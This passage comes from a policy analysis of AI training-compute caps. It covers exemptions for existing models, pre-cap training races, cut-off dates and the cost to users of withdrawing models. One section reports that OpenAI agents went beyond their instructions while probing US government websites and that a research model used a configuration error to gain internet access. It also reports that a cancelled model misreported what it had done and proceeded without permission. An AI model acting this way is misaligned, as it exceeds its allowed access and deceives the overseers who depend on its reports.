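To measure the effect of the lawsuits, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, studied plants that stood to lose their exemption. The best comparison was with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose from stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement reduced investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on their emissions. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, however, found that emissions fell by about 10 per cent just before the lawsuits at plants that were more likely to be sued.

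A looser definition of modification would have allowed more repairs but also let owners run exempt plants almost indefinitely. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that the Bush administration's looser rules encouraged some useful upgrades but discouraged others, because owners had even less reason to build new plants. They conclude that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Congress could have avoided much of the trouble by setting an end date for the exemption, and Revesz and Lienke suggest ending it when a plant turns 30.

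### Oil tankers, halons and machine guns

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, required large oil tankers ordered after 6 July 1993 to have double hulls, which make a spill less likely if the ship runs aground. It exempted existing single-hull tankers only temporarily. From 1995, their owners had to convert them or take them out of service by a certain age, at most 30 years. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that shipyards lacked the capacity to convert the whole fleet at once.

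After the tanker Erika sank off France in 1999 and the Prestige was lost in 2002, governments shortened the exemption, moving the final date for most remaining ships from 2015 to 2010, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. A country could let some of its ships continue after 2010 if they passed an inspection, but only until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first.

The phase-out of single-hull tankers stopped nearly all of the very large ones from operating as tankers, but it let owners convert them to other uses. Of 376 such ships, only three were still in service as tankers by June 2013, according to *Single Hull VLCCs* (2013) by the shipbroker Clarkson. Owners had scrapped 243, turned 60 into floating oil production and storage facilities, and turned 70 into ore carriers. *Vale Ends Use of Converted Very Large Ore Carriers* (Schuler, 2020) reports that one of these ore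 carriers, the Stellar Daisy, sank in the Atlantic in 2017 and that only two of its 24 crew survived.

Halons are firefighting gases that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, developed countries stopped producing halons for most purposes at the end of 1993 but could go on using and recycling their existing stock. Aircraft still carry them. An exemption like this gradually ends by itself, because fires and leaks use up the stock. The European Union moved faster by requiring owners to remove most halon systems by the end of 2003, with exceptions for critical uses such as aircraft.

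In the United States, civilians may own a machine gun only if it was lawfully registered before 19 May 1986. Owners may sell these guns, but nobody can add to the supply. Popular models now sell for tens of thousands of dollars, many times the price of similar semi-automatic rifles, so hardly anyone would scrap one. Some of the registered items are small conversion parts that an owner can legally fit to a much newer rifle, so the weapon can improve while the exempt part stays the same. A developer could likewise give an over-cap model better software tools every year without changing its weights.

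### The case for exemptions

Exemptions have advantages, because it usually costs less to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one. Revesz and Lienke accept this but point out that the saving shrinks over time, as old equipment needs more maintenance and pollution controls get cheaper. The owner of an over-cap model has no equivalent of pollution controls to install, and would lose the use of the model without an exemption. This makes the cost argument for exemptions stronger for AI, at least in the first years.

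Owners also rely on the law as it stands when they invest. Critics reply that laws often change in foreseeable ways, and that nobody protects investors from a fall in demand or a rival's invention. The reliance argument is stronger for a company that trained a model in 2023 than for one training a model today, now that the heads of four leading companies have publicly endorsed slower development.

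Politicians grant exemptions partly because they divide the opposition. Established companies have less to fight about, and future entrants are not yet around to object. But Congress passed the Clean Water Act of 1972 without a full exemption. It gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Revesz and Lienke add that the opposition returns later, because exempt owners keep lobbying to protect their advantage.

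According to Stavins, established firms may want strict rules for newcomers because the rules keep competitors out. A company with an exempt over-cap model could gain from a cap in the same way, and would gain more from a lower cap. Legislators therefore have good reason to check who benefits from the exact level of the cap, though this doesn't show that AI companies are insincere when they call for limits.

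### Would the same thing happen with AI models?

Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm when assets naturally last a long time. By that measure, exempting AI models would probably do less harm if developers kept replacing them within about a year, as they usually do now. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was already selling Fable 5.2 in November. But companies retire models because they have better ones, not because the models wear out, and under a cap no stronger successor might arrive for years. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, matching a 10²⁶ model under a cap of 10²⁴ would take about four years. The exempt model could stay on sale throughout, with its knowledge of the world slowly going out of date.

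The comparison with pollution is less apt. New coal plants were cleaner than old ones, so every delayed retirement did some harm. Without a cap, companies would replace today's AI models with stronger ones, which supporters of a cap consider more dangerous. An exemption is therefore unlikely to make matters worse than having no cap. It could still leave old faults uncorrected, because an owner who might lose the exemption by retraining a model has a reason not to retrain it.

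Market power is a more serious problem. Stavins notes that high profits last only if something keeps new competitors out. A utility could still build a new coal plant if it paid for the scrubber, but a company without an over-cap model could not train one however much it paid. Owners of existing over-cap models could therefore charge more because customers would have few alternatives, even though supply would not be fixed as it is for old machine guns, since owners can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow.

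The advantage of owning an exempt model would depend on the level of the cap. At 10²⁴ operations, dozens of exempt models would compete, and many of them are open-weight, which would hold down prices for ordinary work. At 10²⁶, only a few companies would own exempt models. In both cases, the company with the best model would have the strongest position until a newcomer that complied with the cap caught up. That company would also profit from anything that delayed newcomers, such as a lower cap or tighter limits on research into training methods.

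An expiry date is the most direct remedy. Unlike halons, model weights never run out, so the law has to set the date. It must fall before new models are likely to match the exempted ones, or it will remove only models that others already match. The law could follow the tanker rules and allow extensions only after an inspection and only up to a fixed final date. It would also have to specify which uses must end. Otherwise a company could stop selling a model but keep it for its own research or for distillation, much as shipowners found new work for their tankers.

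The coal cases strongly support defining a modification with a number and writing that number into the law itself, so that a court cannot strike it down as one did the EPA's. For AI, a cumulative limit on each model's further training would work, but the EU's rule for original developers is too loose. A separate allowance for safety repairs, with quick approval, would avoid a deadlock like Detroit Edison's. Inspectors would have to check that the repairs did not also make the model more capable.

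Legislators should also choose the cap and the exemption together. *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* (Revesz and Westfahl Kong, 2011) recommends this for regulation in general, arguing that a milder rule for newcomers with a less generous exemption may work better than a strict rule that few newcomers ever have to meet. Raising a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would halve the time that the owner of an exempt 10²⁶ model stayed ahead. But it would also allow stronger new models, which the cap is meant to prevent, so a shorter exemption is probably the better way to limit the owner's advantage.

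*Prospective Grandfathering* proposes that governments announce a rule for gas-fired power plants well before it takes effect and let the plants' owners recover their costs faster in the meantime. Owners of AI models could earn back much of their investment in the same way, though an early announcement would give them time to train more models before the cut-off date.

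## Would announcing a cap set off a race to train before it starts?

If a government announces a cap months before it starts and exempts every model trained by then, developers have a reason to finish large models quickly. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the exemption is, how much an exempt model would earn, and how much it costs to hurry.

### When it pays to train early

A developer trains early if:

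p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the government adopts the cap and exempts the model. V is the extra profit from holding an exempt model when competitors can no longer train one. C is the cost of hurrying, including the cost of diverting chips from other work.

To use invented figures, suppose an exempt model would earn an extra $0.9 billion a year for four years, so V is $3.6 billion, and hurrying costs $1 billion (C). If p is 0.8, the expected gain is $2.88 billion and the developer trains early. If the government has ruled out exempting any model finished after the announcement, and the developer puts the chance that it will relent at 0.05, the expected gain is $0.18 billion and the developer doesn't hurry. The break-even chance is C/V, or about 0.28.

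For a run already under way, only the cost of finishing it matters. If finishing costs $0.2 billion, the developer will carry on whenever p is above about 6 per cent, so a government would have to be very firm to stop the run.

V also depends on how many other developers rush to train before the cap. If two similar exempt models halved each owner's extra profit and three cut it to a third, a third developer would expect 0.8 × $1.2 billion, or $0.96 billion, and would stay out. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017), a working paper on trucks, uses the same reasoning. In its model, firms buy trucks ahead of a rule until competition from the extra trucks eliminates the windfall. AI developers don't know what their rivals are training, so too many might rush.

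The rule doesn't account for the possibility that the cap never passes. The developer would then still have a model to sell, which makes hurrying to train one less risky.

### Trucks, woodpeckers and wetlands

In 2001 the EPA set stricter emission standards for heavy trucks from the 2007 model year. It expected the standards to add $3,230 to a truck's price at first, while industry analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000, on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) used monthly American sales from 1991 to 2015 to look for changes around the start date that oil prices, economic output and the time of year didn't explain. It found that buyers bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standards took effect, and that sales fell by a similar amount afterwards. The extra trucks caused up to $118 million of environmental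 damage over their lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck.

Lam and Bausell (2007) had found a similar rush before an earlier deadline, with truck production 20 to 23 per cent higher in the preceding six months. ERM (2022), an environmental consultancy, disagrees. It compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around four standards, including the one for 2007, and generally found no such pattern in production or sales, though some of its results were significant. Kenny Vieth, an analyst at ACT Research, called that conclusion nonsense, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reported. The evidence for a rush in 2006 is fairly strong, but it doesn't follow that every new standard causes one. In January 2026, after a year of doubt about whether the EPA would delay its 2027 standard, some fleets were considering only a small early purchase,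 according to Lockridge (2026), in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?*

Landowners have also acted early to avoid the US Endangered Species Act. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and landowners may not damage its habitat once it occupies their land, but they can legally cut the trees before it arrives. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) compared 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being harvested if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171. They estimated that the extra cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies.

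That response is modest, given that protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber and that those who grew trees only for timber lost little by cutting early. The government had protected the species since 1970, so the study measured how owners reacted to the risk that an existing rule would reach their land, not how they reacted to a new rule. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. Owners may have had less reason to cut because the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidance in 1992 that halved the area an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it began to promise no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing birds.

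Reactions to a newly proposed rule can be much larger. Lueck and Michael also recount that after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes residents of one North Carolina town felling mature pines while officials were still looking for habitat to map.

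### Nuclear tests and chip orders

In August 1958 the US president approved another nuclear test series in Nevada, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The laboratories had to finish by midnight on 31 October, the day test-ban talks were due to open. They carried out 29 tests in October, four of them on the last day, and cancelled one because bad weather delayed it past the deadline. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) counts 77 American tests that year, more than in the three previous record years combined. It attributes the surge partly to the coming moratorium and partly to an arms race that was already speeding up.

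A later treaty gave the two superpowers much longer notice. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. Between late October 1975 and mid-March 1976, the United States carried out 11 tests with estimated yields above the limit, the largest at about 1,200 kilotons. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a Soviet negotiator's account, cites press reports of only seven such American tests in the five years from 1969 to 1973. The press may have missed some, but the account also notes that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s, so the coming limit is a likely reason for the burst of large tests.

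Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's A800 chips in 2023, when they expected tighter American export controls, with about $4 billion of that due for delivery in 2024. In October 2023, the US government extended its controls to the A800 with 30 days' notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately, before most of the chips had been delivered. Demand for AI chips was also soaring that year, so it is unclear how much of the order was due to the expected controls.

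### When the rush is small

Economists use the term "green paradox" for the idea that a planned climate policy can increase pollution before it starts. Owners of coal or oil who expect lower sales later may sell more now, which lowers the price and increases use.

*Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) tested whether announcing a future limit on pollution increases pollution before the limit starts. It studied the Acid Rain Program, an American scheme to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants. Coal prices fell after the announcement, as the theory predicts. The paper found some indication that plants burned more coal, but no evidence that they switched to coal with more sulphur. Market conditions and other regulations largely prevented the paradox.

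Two studies of a US climate bill that failed in 2010 found somewhat larger effects. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, estimated that the legislative process may have raised emissions by over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, only about 0.2 per cent of annual US emissions. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* used daily changes in a prediction market's odds on the bill and found that oil futures prices fell when the bill's chances improved. It estimated that passage would have increased world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 per cent. These results suggest that developers might react to a cap while legislators are still debating it, even if it never becomes law.

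A training cap resembles the nuclear limits more than the truck standard, because it forbids training above the limit outright and few organisations can train at the largest scale. Truck buyers also brought forward purchases they would otherwise have made later, whereas a rush to train before a cap would add models that the cap would have prevented.

### How much could developers train in time?

The chips available and the time needed for training would limit a rush. If training achieves 40 per cent of an H100 chip's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run takes roughly this long.

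| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone who could rent 1,000 chips for a month could train an over-cap model before the cap took effect. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would limit the race to the largest companies, such as xAI, which already had about 200,000 chips at one site in 2025.

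These times cover computation alone. A developer also has to prepare data, test the method on small models, recover from failures and do post-training. It could avoid much of that work by running a familiar method with more compute, although the result might be worse than a carefully planned model.

Computation for one run is cheap compared with the possible reward. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. The hypothetical $1 billion would pay for about 7 × 10²⁶, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The main constraint is more likely to be the chips' other uses, since a company that moves chips to a rushed run has fewer for customers and experiments.

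Leading developers already train as if they were in a race, so an announcement might add little to their total compute, but it could change how they use it. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations but could probably have made some of them larger. A future cap at 10²⁶ would give such a company a reason to train a larger model than it needs so that it has an exempt one.

The length of notice therefore matters a lot. A month's notice would mostly let developers finish frontier runs already under way, while six months would let many start and finish new ones. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would also more than double in size over those six months.

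### Setting the date on the day of the announcement

The MIRI draft agreement sets its cut-off at entry into force, so developers could train new over-cap models while governments were still negotiating, signing and ratifying it, and then keep them. Miotti's treaty has no exemption, so p would be close to zero and developers would gain little by rushing.

A government that wants to exempt existing models can avoid most of this problem by setting the cut-off date on the day it announces the cap. Tax authorities do this routinely. In Britain, a new tobacco duty often applies from 6 p.m. on the day of the Budget speech, months before Parliament passes the full law, which gives shops little time to stock up at the old rate. In the United States, Congress sometimes backdates a tax change to the day a member introduced the bill or a committee acted on it.

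The usual objection is that people should be able to know the law when they act. The legislature may amend or reject what a minister announces, so companies would have to obey a rule that might never become law, and a minister could stop an industry just by issuing a press release. Australia's Senate partly addressed this objection in 1988, when it resolved that if the government had not published a tax bill within six months of announcing it, the Senate would move the bill's starting date to the day of publication. A training cap could use a similar time limit.

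American courts accept a good deal of backdating in tax law. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a change that reached back about 14 months, partly because Congress had acted promptly to correct a mistake. The Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was lawful at the time, but a legislature could comply by leaving past training unpunished and denying the model an exemption from then on. The developer would lose the future use of the model, though it would have had fair warning before spending the money.

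A cut-off date before the announcement would also stop developers who guessed that a cap was coming, but it would be much harder to defend because they would have had no warning. Developers could guess early now that AI companies' own leaders have endorsed slower development. Those who expect a cut-off to be imposed later may also hesitate to slow down voluntarily, since a delayed model could miss the exemption. For example, a cut-off before January would leave Anthropic without an exempt model from the pretraining run it has delayed.

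If starting a run by the cut-off date is enough for an exemption from the cap, developers can start dozens of runs the night before and continue them for years. If the model must be on sale by that date, they may release it before they have finished testing it. The safest rule is to require that the weights exist in their final form on that date, and to count all later training towards a separate limit. This still rewards developers for finishing quickly, so the cut-off date should not be announced in advance.

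### Standstills, lists and expiry dates

Governments negotiating a cap could agree to stop over-cap training at once while they talk. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests partly worked this way. When it was due to start in March 1976, neither country had ratified the treaty, and talks on explosions for civilian purposes were continuing. The White House (1976) announced that it expected neither side to test weapons above 150 kilotons in the meantime and that it had no immediate plans to do so itself. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. A standstill in July 1974 would have prevented the 11 late American tests.

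A standstill on training does not stop developers from preparing to train. The Soviet Union ended the earlier moratorium on nuclear tests in September 1961 with a surprise series of tests, and the United States carried out 96 the following year. AI developers could likewise collect chips and data during the talks and start training as soon as the talks failed. If the talks dragged on, companies that obeyed the standstill would also fall behind any that trained in secret.

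Another remedy is to exempt only the models on a named list. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the battleships that each navy could keep. Ships still under construction generally had to be scrapped or converted into aircraft carriers, but Japan won an exemption for the nearly complete Mutsu, as the history site Old Tokyo recounts. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A list removes most of the incentive to start a new training run, but every company with a nearly finished run would have reason to bargain for an exemption. Governments would also need to know which models exist, and several of the strongest are not public. A company that kept a model secret should lose the exemption for it.

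An expiring exemption reduces V. In the invented example, a one-year exemption would be worth $0.9 billion instead of $3.6 billion. Even with a 0.8 chance of getting it, the developer would expect to gain $0.72 billion, which is less than the cost of hurrying. But the developer might expect to win an extension. A year might also be long enough to use the model for research or distillation, whose benefits would outlast the exemption.

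Setting the cut-off at the announcement is the strongest of these remedies, because it can bring p close to zero without waiting for a treaty or knowing about every model. It fails if developers expect the government to give way. Japan's success with the Mutsu suggests that developers would sometimes be right, so an expiry date is a useful second protection.

### When governments race each other

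A government may want its companies to finish a training run because it fears that a rival country will finish one first. The figures below are invented scores for how well one government does, where higher is better.

| | Rival stops | Rival finishes its run |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 3 | 0 |
| We finish our run | 2 | 1 |

If the government thinks its rival will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 3q and finishing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. It should stop only if q is above one half. If having the only new model were worth 4 instead of 2, finishing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust would not be enough and an agreement would need penalties for finishing.

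Supporters of a cap tend to think the first table is closer to the truth, because a more dangerous model also threatens its owner. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of military or economic power will disagree. Its domestic cut-off date may also be less believable, because its companies can expect a national security exemption.

In both cases, a simultaneous stop that each side can check is better than a future date. The Soviet Union carried out two more nuclear tests in the first days of November 1958, after the American deadline, but the United States did not resume testing and the moratorium survived. Each side could quickly detect a large explosion, though, while a government that suspected a secret training run would have less evidence.

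### Proving when a model was trained

A developer could compute a cryptographic hash of a model's weights and deposit it with a regulator on the cut-off date. The hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint for the file, and changing even one weight would produce a different hash. If the developer later showed a file with the matching hash, the regulator would know that the file had existed on that date. The hash would not reveal the weights. The regulator could not rely on the file's date stamp, because the file's owner can change it.

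A hash shows that a file existed, but not how much compute went into it or whether training had finished. A developer might register hashes for hundreds of half-trained versions and choose among them later. The law could prevent that by limiting how many each company may register and by counting any further training. It would also need to treat compressed copies as the same model, since compression changes the hash. Any model without a registered hash would count as new unless the developer proved it was older.

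Regulators could compare the claimed dates with records of chip use and electricity. They could also ask the model about recent events. If it knew about something that happened after the cut-off date without looking it up, its developer must have trained it after that date. If it didn't, that would prove little, because a developer can leave recent text out of the training data.

The nuclear treaty offers a way to improve such estimates. Seismic readings depend on the local rock, so each country agreed to give the other the yield, time, depth and position of two past explosions in each distinct testing area. Developers could similarly give inspectors full records of a few completed runs, including chip logs and power use. Inspectors could then compare a disputed run's records with these to estimate how large it was and when it ended.

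## What would withdrawal cost the people who use the models?

When a government withdraws a model, the people using it move to the best one still permitted. They lose the difference in value between the two, plus the time and money they spend switching. This loss is much smaller than the total value of AI to them. It also differs from what they pay for the model, since many pay nothing and the rest can spend the subscription money on something else. The right comparison is with a cap that leaves existing models in use. Either way, users would miss the stronger models that a cap prevents, so that loss comes from the cap, not the rollback.

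### How large is the loss?

The gap shrinks as developers build better models below the cap. If it shrinks steadily, a user's total loss is about:

L = S + D × T / 2

S is the one-off cost of switching, D is the initial yearly loss from using the weaker model, and T is the number of years until a permitted model matches the withdrawn one. The outsider's guess is that Fable 5.0 was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency triples each year, the catch-up formula gives a T for a model of that size of about 5.2 years under a cap of 10²⁴ and 1 year under a cap of 10²⁶.

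Suppose a software firm would spend $200,000 on testing a new model and rewriting its instructions. Using the weaker model would at first cost it $300,000 a year under the lower cap and $50,000 a year under the higher one. Its total loss would be $980,000 under the lower cap and $225,000 under the higher. In this invented example, most of the loss comes from having a weaker model under the lower cap, but from having to switch under the higher one.

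OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, gives a rough idea of what users would have left under a cap of 10²⁴ operations. Training it took roughly 210,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 3 × 10²³ operations at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. By OpenAI's figures, it correctly answered 71.5 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and solved 60.7 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best closed models had passed 90 and 80 per cent on these tests by the end of 2025, so the small model made about three times as many mistakes in science and twice as many in programming. Both small and large models have improved since then, and today's gap could be wider or narrower.

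Short tests also understate the gap between models on long jobs, where one mistake can spoil everything after it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job 82 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it 36 per cent of the time.

Under a cap of 10²⁶, users would probably lose much less, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. The difference between one generation of models and the next is a reasonable estimate of what they would lose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" at its release in September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, against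 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user repeated each failed task until it worked, a success would take about 55 minutes on average with the newer model and 114 with the older. A business that runs thousands of such tasks would notice the loss, but the older model can still complete most of them. OpenAI does not publish Astra's training compute, so nobody outside the company knows whether a cap of 10²⁶ would remove it.

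### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service in late April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The block came without warning and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italian users with similar people elsewhere.

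Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used hourly data on the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They measured how Italians' output changed after Italy blocked ChatGPT and subtracted the change among programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered, a loss of about one working day per programmer.

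Kreitmeir and Raschky also built a comparison group of other countries whose internet habits had closely matched Italy's before the block. Italians made more use than that group of tools for getting around censorship, including the Tor network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways round the block, and that finding them took working time. The recovery therefore did not mean that Italians had learned to work without ChatGPT.

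The same economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the large initial fall look less certain. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Some beginners may have been wasting time on poor answers. The average effect of a withdrawal can therefore combine gains for some users with losses for others.

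Italy's experience is a poor guide to how much a rollback would hurt users today. ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Italians could also reach ChatGPT by making their connection appear to come from another country. If every country withdrew a closed model, users would have no foreign service to connect to and would have to use a weaker model or an illegal copy of an open-weight one.

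### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmer conversational style.

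On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 by OpenAI's count, so that share could mean several hundred thousand people. The share also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

Some users still objected strongly. TechRadar quoted one who urged others to start petitions. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described people trying to recreate the model themselves and included a psychologist's explanation of why they found it hard to give it up. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on most tests, so a government that compared only benchmark scores would wrongly conclude that these users had gained from the change.

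OpenAI never completely withdrew GPT-4o, because it kept the model available through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A legal ban on using the model would end that access too.

For businesses, the problem was often a deadline. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Patel (2026) said a live system depended on a smaller model and asked whether that model would disappear from Microsoft's cloud service on 31 March, about six weeks later. Even if the replacement is better, such a customer may have to change its instructions to the model, test the results again and explain any differences to clients.

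### What OpenAI removed in September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. Within hours it paused the training of its latest models, the second such pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reports in late September gave the impression that OpenAI was withdrawing its AI from the public.

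Three days later, news emerged that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the new version was less lazy, but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. The company said the update "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily.

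Customers do not seem to have lost anything they already had. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, records additions on 22 and 29 September and no withdrawals. The later addition was "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. OpenAI gave the public these additional agents in the same week that it cancelled the update.

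OpenAI's own staff were the ones who lost access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 23 October, after barring internet access during frontier training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

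When a developer cancels a release, users lose only the improvement they would have had. Nobody has built a business on the model, so the switching cost S is zero. Removing a recent update disrupts users only slightly more. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, three days after releasing it (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). Users went back to the version they had been using the week before. The switching cost grows with every month that people spend adapting their work to a model, so a government that expects to withdraw a model will disrupt users less by doing so early.

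### Who would lose most?

The figure of more than a billion AI users comes largely from companies' own counts and includes people who would barely notice a change of model. An independent survey by the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of how many rely on it.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of what users would lose. For a 2026 paper in Science, Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to millions of contributions on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised programmers' output by only 3.6 per cent. Without AI, programmers would have written most of that code themselves. The data end around the start of 2025, and today's models can do much longer jobs, so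 the loss would now be larger. METR's work at Anthropic suggests it would be especially large for AI researchers.

Security teams could lose more than most users, because a weaker model may miss a flaw altogether. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", and the model can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. At first only vetted participants in OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use the model. Other customers complained about the wait, and Altman promised broader access soon. A rollback could use similar vetting to let defenders keep access after everyone else lost it.

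Some of the people harmed would live in countries that had never agreed to the cap. Most of the leading closed models are American, so if the United States ordered their withdrawal everywhere, customers in Brazil or Kenya would lose them too. If it ordered withdrawal only at home, foreign firms could keep using models that their American competitors could not. Many Americans would then presumably connect through another country, as the Italians did.

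Countries outside the agreement that have strong models of their own would lose little and could gain customers. This would make staying out more attractive, especially under a cap of 10²⁴, where the gap between permitted and forbidden models is widest. The model owners' losses are separate from the users' losses, because a company can lose billions in revenue even when its customers easily find a substitute.

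### Immediate or gradual withdrawal?

A phase-out can make switching easier because users can finish projects on the old model, run the new one alongside it and fix problems before the deadline. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period in which customers can keep using some older models while they adapt their tools. Business customers also kept GPT-5 for six days longer than most users, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

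The two retirements of GPT-4o suggest that a withdrawal is easier on users when they have time to switch models. OpenAI reversed the first, sudden removal after a day. It did not reverse the second, which came six months later, when most users had already moved on. But OpenAI had also improved the replacement during those months to address some of the complaints, so better models may have helped as much as the extra time.

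A one-year phase-out might halve the hypothetical software firm's switching cost and would shorten how long the firm has to use a weaker model.

| Cap and timing | Switching | Weaker model | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, immediate | $200,000 | $780,000 | $980,000 |
| 10²⁴, after one year | $100,000 | $509,000 | $609,000 |
| 10²⁶, immediate | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| 10²⁶, after one year | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

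The saving on switching is real, because the firm does the same work with less disruption. The rest comes from using the over-cap model for another year, during which society remains exposed to its danger. Under the looser cap, a year's delay would also defeat most of the rollback's purpose, since permitted models would have caught up by the time it took effect.

A phase-out therefore suits a government that is withdrawing models as a precaution. If a model is causing serious harm now, each month of notice prolongs that harm, and the government would do better to suspend the model at once and help important users switch. When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, they could still use the company's other models. A sudden rollback under a cap of 10²⁴ would remove those too, so hospitals, security teams and other critical users would need a tested replacement before the order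 took effect.

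## Would governments have to compensate the owners?

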